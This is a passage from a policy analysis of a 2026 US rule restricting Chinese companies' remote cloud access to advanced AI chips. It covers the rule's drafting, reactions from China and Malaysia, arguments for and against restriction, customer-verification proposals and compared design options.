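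| An American cloud company sends H100s to Singapore for European customers | No, but the supplier must report it |
| An American cloud company sends 1,000 H100s to Singapore for Alibaba | Yes, because of the customer |
| ByteDance rents 60,000 Blackwells in Virginia | No |

BIS also chose not to control finished models. The new rule abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its classification for the parameters of powerful models. A Chinese company that trains a model on licensed chips in Malaysia, or on any number of chips in Virginia, can generally download it to Hangzhou.

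The headquarters test could leave another gap. A start-up founded in China might no longer count as Chinese under this rule if it moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent company in China. BIS tells suppliers to investigate direct and indirect control from China. That should catch a move that exists only on paper, but a genuine move would be harder to challenge.

### Who wrote the rule

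The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, ordered and wrote this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

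The press release does not explain why. The rule came out days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed, and after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. The wording may have been meant to show that the White House had taken charge, or to let Commerce distance itself from a policy it had not chosen. Other departments wrote the rule, but BIS now has to interpret it, decide on licenses and answer public comments.

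BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and this haste may explain some of the uncertainty about counting customers and past rentals. It did the same in October 2022, when it feared that Chinese buyers would stockpile chips. An operator could likewise have rushed to buy chips before a license requirement took effect, but that risk is a weaker reason for skipping comments on how to treat existing contracts.

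### China's response

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for American rules that apply to companies in other countries. It describes this rule fairly well, since a Malaysian operator can need American permission to serve a Chinese customer from a building in Malaysia.

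The commerce ministry went further, saying China would "take countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests if the United States insisted on going its own way (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It also said the rule departed from the consensus the two countries' leaders had reached.

Neither ministry said what China might do. Its most obvious option is to limit rare earth exports, since it had paused new limits on them as part of the November 2025 truce. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the threat came days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet. It may therefore have been partly a bargaining position. The rule still took effect on November 19, but under case-by-case review Trump could offer to approve rentals for particular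 Chinese companies without changing the rule.

### Malaysia and the data center industry

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Banks had become nervous before the rule appeared. On November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia had stopped, according to banking executives. The Megaspeed investigation and the expectation of new controls probably explain that halt, so it can't be counted as an effect of the rule.

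Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply with the rule and that the government was investigating alleged reexports of chips. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data center services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). The rule took effect on November 19, so some operators may have had to comply before their government could tell them what the rule required.

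Companies also wanted clearer guidance and help dealing with the licenses, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Morrison Foerster urged data center operators, chip designers and factories to review their contracts and customer checks promptly, and to consider raising their concerns with BIS through trade associations. It said parts of the rule were unexpected and would have major implications for a wide range of industries.

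By December 1 Johari had told parliament that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips, and had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). BIS will collect much of this information through license applications and monthly reports, but it may have to determine that disclosure is in the national interest before giving Malaysia the list.

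## The case for and against restricting cloud access

The November rule made it US policy to restrict cloud rental, but BIS still decides how readily to grant licenses, and Congress may extend the controls to data centers in the United States. Supporters of restriction say it makes little sense to ban sales of chips that Chinese companies can rent. Opponents have argued that renting American chips to Chinese companies is safer than selling them, because the US government can monitor rentals and stop them.

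### The gap in a ban on sales

Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls, Tan reports. A chip trains a model equally well whether the developer owns it or rents it, so a reason to refuse the sale is usually a reason to refuse the rental too. The main exception is military equipment that has to work in the field. Tan's examples are autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which require an army to have the chips themselves. Intelligence analysis and the training of large models work well over a network.

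Michelle Nie of the think tank CNAS argues in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) that American cloud services could supply the computing power China lacks, and that progress in civilian AI contributes to military technology.

China rents enough computing power to add substantially to its own supply. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the low estimate of Chinese rental, 670,000 H100-equivalents, and calculates that it would raise China's compute by about 60 percent. That implies a starting total of about 1.1 million, which seems to leave out smuggled chips. With those included, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the increase would be about 35 percent.

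Opponents can reply that companies cut off from rental will get chips some other way. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe now that Southeast Asia is harder to use. But smugglers charge a large markup, so a company that switched from renting chips to buying smuggled ones would get less compute for its money. It would also risk losing the chips in transit. So smuggling would probably replace only part of the compute these companies had rented.

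### If AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic and others who want tight controls expect AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI. Rhodium Group describes this as a spectrum, from AI that helps write code and make chips run more efficiently, which developers have used for years, to models that build their successors without human help, which are not yet possible but may be close. Like human researchers, AI systems that do research need compute for experiments, but they also need it to run, so a country with ten times the chips could run many more of them.

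If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months could mean much more than it does now. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and AI makes their research four times as fast. Their lead would equal a year of progress at today's pace, unless Chinese developers sped up as much.

Another argument for restrictions concerns safety. Anthropic wants American companies to slow down when necessary to make their models safer, and, as Rhodium Group explains the argument, the companies can do so only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang and other opponents of the controls see AI-assisted research as an ordinary step in the technology's development, and they expect controls to push China to make its own chips sooner.

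Much of this disagreement is about timing. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicting that the restrictions will help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". The analyst Ben Thompson is similarly skeptical, reasoning that if the most important advances are ten or more years away, China will probably have developed its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue.

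The short-term case is stronger for cloud restrictions than for most export controls. A ban on sales takes years to have its full effect because companies keep the chips they have already bought, whereas a rental can end within months. Any boost to Chinese chipmakers takes longer because they have to build factories. Someone who expects decisive advances by 2028 therefore has a much stronger reason to restrict rental than someone who expects them in 2040.

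### Watching rented chips and cutting them off

The most careful argument against a general ban is in Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Heim and Egan argue that the US government can do very little about who uses a chip or what for once it is in China, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time and already tracks how much computing each customer uses for billing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes the same contrast when discussing chip sales, warning that the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

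Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of any customer whose use could reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Providers would refuse that much compute to organizations on the Entity List, but the government would not yet ban other Chinese customers. Every six months, the government would also collect figures on how much compute each region was renting, to spot unusual growth below the threshold.

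A provider could do much of this monitoring without reading a customer's programs. The number of chip-hours billed sets an upper limit on the operations a customer could have performed, and the provider could set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The type of cluster a customer orders and the traffic pattern between its chips can help distinguish training from inference. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s and cost about $350 million at 2023 cloud prices. They thought fewer than a dozen organizations were training at that scale, so providers would probably notice such a run.

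They opposed a general ban partly because they expected American companies to build each new generation of models first. The government would learn about the dangers from those models, and could then cut off Chinese customers before they caught up.

That plan requires the government to act within China's lag, which recent estimates put at two to eight months. The November rule gave operators 90 days to get licenses for existing rentals, so even an immediate decision could take effect too late. Cutting off access also would not affect models customers have already trained and downloaded.

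A more basic difficulty is that Heim and Egan were writing about American cloud companies, while Chinese companies rent mostly from others. The US government can't order an Indonesian operator to cut off a customer. It can threaten the operator's future supply of chips, but that is slower and works only if the operator wants more. The government can therefore monitor and stop rentals most easily in American data centers, where Chinese companies rent the least.

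Another argument for waiting, from Tan, is that the United States can use cloud controls only once, and that using them early would give up future leverage for small gains. "Only once" seems too strong, because BIS can tighten or loosen individual licenses as often as it likes. But Chinese companies would learn from the first cutoff not to depend on foreign data centers, so later threats would probably have less force.

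If the US restricted cloud access, its intelligence agencies might also lose information about Chinese AI, though Tan says the value of that information is an open question. But the prospect of surveillance already seems to keep most Chinese customers away from American cloud companies. The intelligence argument therefore supports moving those customers to American providers, and is a poor reason to keep letting them rent from Malaysian ones.

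### Where the customers would go

In 2023, Georgetown's CSET advised BIS against restricting American cloud companies' service to Chinese customers. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET expected few Chinese customers to want foreign chips while the performance gap between chips in China and elsewhere was still small. It thought a restriction would push customers to non-US providers, speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI.

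The gap is no longer small. Huawei's 950DT has less than a quarter of the TPP of a B200, and Chinese companies now rent American chips on a large scale. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, who worked on CSET's cloud proposals in 2023, called the November rule "long-overdue" in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026), written with Sam Bresnick. Their support for the rule is consistent with the earlier advice, which depended on how much Chinese companies needed foreign chips.

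The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues in *Beyond Chips* that when the United States acts alone, foreign companies take the business that American ones lose. This was a good objection to rules that covered only American cloud companies. It is weaker against the November rule, which also covers foreign operators that use American chips. They can avoid the license requirement only by using other chips, which mostly means Chinese ones.

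Tan worries that foreign data centers might choose Chinese chips to avoid checking customers, which costs money and drives some away. Losing customers in Southeast Asia would hurt the United States because analysts expect the region's market for shared data center space to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Countries that stopped buying American chips might also stop following American technical standards.

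Feldgoise and colleagues point out that China has few advanced chips to export for now. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds the common reply that Beijing will support its chipmakers whatever Washington does. Both points are persuasive for the next year or two, but they would become weaker if Chinese production grew quickly, because Huawei would then have chips to sell abroad.

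The revenue at stake is substantial but small compared with the AI industry as a whole. Renting 1.03 million H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $18 billion, though long contracts probably cost less. Most of the money goes to data center operators in Asia, who might find other tenants if demand for AI chips stays high.

The first reports since the rule took effect suggest that cloud operators won't easily find tenants to replace their Chinese ones. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the rule, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not fill existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had reportedly paused loans for related projects. Some of this may be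 temporary caution while companies wait for licenses and guidance. Chips that one operator sells to another also keep working, so the operators' losses don't reduce the world's computing power.

Renting chips to Chinese developers can also cost American companies revenue. Supporters of cloud controls argue that it helps those developers match American models sooner and more cheaply, and then take customers from American competitors. Nvidia and cloud operators gain from the rentals, but OpenAI and Anthropic may lose revenue.

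### Finding the real user

Tan writes that a Chinese customer can hide its ownership behind a shell company, hide its engineers' location with a virtual private network, or split a large job among several data centers so that no single operator sees all of it. Nie points out that it took journalists reading Chinese procurement documents to discover Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips through Amazon.

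In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to ask who their customers were. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a proposal written with CNAS, explained that without a duty to collect this information, a provider would be liable under a new control only if BIS later found out that it had known who its customer was. Providers would therefore have an incentive not to identify their customers.

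Heim and Egan propose adapting the "know your customer" rules that make banks check who they are dealing with. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers' ultimate owners and senior staff. To catch customers who split their work between providers, the providers could use private set intersection. Each provider encrypts its list of customers near the limit, and a calculation on the encrypted lists shows which names appear on both. Two providers could discover that the same company was renting 700 H100s from each of them without revealing their other customers. The method would miss a customer that used a different shell company for each contract, unless both providers had traced the shell companies to the same owner.

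These checks would cost much less than those in banking. American and Canadian financial companies spent about $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they have enormous numbers of small customers, whereas few AI developers rent thousands of chips. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. The November limit is higher, at 757 H100s, so a provider will usually have negotiated with any direct customer near it.

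Resellers and groups of related shell companies are the hard cases. A determined Chinese developer could use them to run many medium-sized jobs, but they are much less likely to hide a cluster as large as ByteDance's in Malaysia.

### Host countries and retaliation

Cloud controls extend American law to data centers in other countries, and Tan expects host governments to object to losing revenue and business relationships. Malaysia's requests for clarification in November were milder, perhaps because its operators still need American chips.

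Heim and Egan wanted the United States to agree on common customer checks with other countries that have many data centers, starting with Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. They warned that if Washington acted alone, AI developers might move to less regulated countries, and American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. The November rule makes such a transfer less useful, since it covers American chips whoever owns them. But other governments have no equivalent control, so the United States has to enforce the rule in places where it has few inspectors.

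Retaliation is the drawback with the clearest precedent. China responded to the 2025 rule on listed companies' subsidiaries with broad restrictions on rare earth exports, and a truce later suspended both measures. Tan notes that American tariffs had also provoked Beijing, so the rule was only part of the cause. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare earth magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, and it could threaten to restrict exports again.

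Supporters of restriction think it gives the United States bargaining power too. A Chinese company that can't rent Blackwells has more reason to want licensed H200s, so an offer to sell them is worth more. But the United States can use that power only by agreeing to sell chips or relax controls, which many supporters of restriction want to prevent.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group have estimated how two policies would affect the compute gap, which they measure as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through US hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales.

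| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. Restricting cloud access accounts for only part of that increase, because the scenario also ends smuggling and H200 sales. The earlier tally of China's compute allows a rough estimate of that part. Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million of the roughly 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the tally. Removing only those would widen a sixfold gap to about 8 times. Removing the smuggled chips and licensed H200s as well would widen it to about 11 times, close to Rhodium Group's 12. Rented chips make up more than half of the compute removed in this calculation, which somewhat understates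 their importance because smuggled chips already in China would keep working after the smuggling stopped.

The gap in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Under strict enforcement, the gap is more than three times as large as under the hyperscaler deal if production grows slowly, but less than twice as large if it grows quickly. Opponents of restriction say that strict controls would themselves speed up Chinese production. If the controls moved China from the slow case to the fast one, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times, the same as under the hyperscaler deal with slow growth. The United States would still have had a larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects decisive AI advances before 2030.

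Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled policy between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the government from committing to either. They also say any coherent policy has to stop smuggling and unregulated rental first. This includes the hyperscaler deal, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent from American providers if they could still rent freely from Malaysian ones.

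### Comparing the designs

The table shows how seven possible restrictions on cloud access would apply to the same four rentals. It assumes that the customer is a commercial Chinese company that is not on the Entity List, and that local operators own the chips in Japan and Malaysia. The second rental is about the size of DeepSeek-V3's main training run.

| Design | 100 H100s in Japan | 2,048 H100s in Japan for 54 days | 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 60,000 Blackwells in Virginia |
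|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban, including US data centers | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Size threshold abroad (the November rule) | Allowed | License | License | Allowed |
| The same threshold, including US data centers | Allowed | License | License | License |
| Identification and reporting by US cloud companies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed, with reporting |
| License for training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Allowed | Allowed | License for such a run | License for such a run |
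| Rental only from US hyperscalers | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed from a hyperscaler |
| Ban on military and intelligence users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Although a full ban is the easiest design to explain, it is the hardest to justify for small customers. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a hundred H100s would take years, but providers would still have to investigate every customer who rented that many. Tan also warns against restricting foreign companies that use American clouds for ordinary work such as video streaming and file storage. Limiting the ban to export-controlled AI chips would mostly avoid this.

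Limiting only the largest training runs is much less disruptive, but it does not cover inference and would have missed the Chinese models that caused the most concern. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Heim and Egan chose that threshold in 2023 because it excluded every model then in existence, and they expected the government to change it as AI developed.

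The November threshold is far stricter, limiting Chinese customers to 757 H100s, compared with the 48,000 needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. Because it limits how fast customers can compute, an operator can check it by counting chips, whereas a threshold based on total operations requires the operator to track each customer's use and decide which jobs belong to the same run. Tan would have set the licensing threshold higher, requiring licenses only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. He would have started with strict identity checks on Entity List organizations and their affiliates, and audits of customers above a compute threshold.

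Identification and reporting would not deny anyone compute unless the government added a ban. They would help with every other design, because none can work if providers don't know their customers. Nie says both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such rules. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies might also have to keep records of the computing they do for themselves, because a rule covering only cloud companies would reveal nothing about a developer that owned its data centers.

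A ban on military and intelligence users would match the original justification for the chip controls most closely. CSET examined this option in 2023, a year after Congress expanded BIS's power over Americans who support foreign military, security and intelligence services. Military users would be hard to identify, since CSET thought it nearly impossible to say with confidence that any Chinese organization was purely commercial. This power also covered only Americans, so a French cloud company in Indonesia could avoid the control by keeping its American employees out of the sale.

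Letting Chinese companies rent advanced chips only from US hyperscalers would keep the advantages that Heim and Egan saw in cloud access. American companies would hold the chips, the US government could order them to cut off access, and the revenue would go to the United States. But Chinese customers would risk American surveillance, and some would turn to Huawei or smugglers to avoid it. By Rhodium Group's figures, this policy would also let China narrow the gap with the United States, so it suits a government that values control and revenue more than the size of its lead.

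### Data centers in the United States

The November rule may push Chinese customers toward data centers in the United States, which it doesn't cover. Tan argued in May 2026 that the government should restrict rental in the United States and abroad together, because restricting only rental abroad would encourage this shift. People who trust monitoring might welcome the shift, because the government has the most power to watch and stop customers who use US data centers, though that power is of limited use without a requirement to report those customers.

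Congress would have to decide which cloud services to cover. IAPS says the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents computing power and installs its own programs. A Chinese developer could avoid the restrictions by using a platform service, where the cloud company manages the software and the customer supplies data and trains a model. IAPS recommends covering platform services too. The Senate version also applies only to items on the Commerce Control List and to users connected to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

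The House version seems broad enough to cover finished software that people use online. BIS could then restrict access to American AI models as well as the chips that run them. The government has already tried to restrict models under other powers. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or transfer them to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access to the models, although it was unclear whether the letter covered people who only used them online. IAPS thinks a law covering online software could be useful if Congress said clearly what BIS may control. Otherwise, BIS could also restrict who uses American chatbots under a law meant to stop ByteDance from renting GPUs.

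### Chinese clouds and Chinese models

Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also run data centers abroad and rent computing power to local customers. In its comment on the October 2023 rule, CSET called these data centers the most worrying route to restricted chips, but considered it closed because BIS had begun requiring licenses for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Cory told a congressional commission in 2021 that Chinese cloud companies could operate freely in the United States while China made American ones form joint ventures and share their know-how. He objected to this as unfair trade, but the same freedom now gives Chinese companies access to chips they can't buy at home.

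The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese cloud companies to compete abroad. Suppose Alibaba rents 1,000 H100s from an operator in Jakarta to serve Indonesian shops. The operator would probably need a license because its customer is Chinese, even if every final user is Indonesian. An American cloud company could serve the same shops without that restriction.

Chinese AI models can spread through American data centers without any Chinese company renting a chip. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so an American company can download the models, run them on its own Nvidia chips and charge customers to use them. Feldgoise and colleagues found at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offering DeepSeek's latest model. They argue that hosting these models undermines the administration's aim of leading in both chips and models, because American infrastructure helps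 Chinese models gain users worldwide and earns their developers revenue.

Publishing their models may also help Chinese developers cope with their shortage of chips. Serving users takes a lot of compute, and American companies that host a Chinese model supply that compute themselves. Stricter limits on renting cloud compute could therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish.

The remote access rule doesn't address this, because the Chinese developer isn't using the chips. A ban on hosting would be hard to enforce, since anyone can copy the parameters, and it would take cheap models away from American businesses. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best ones. The committee's first recommendation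 is to build an American alternative.
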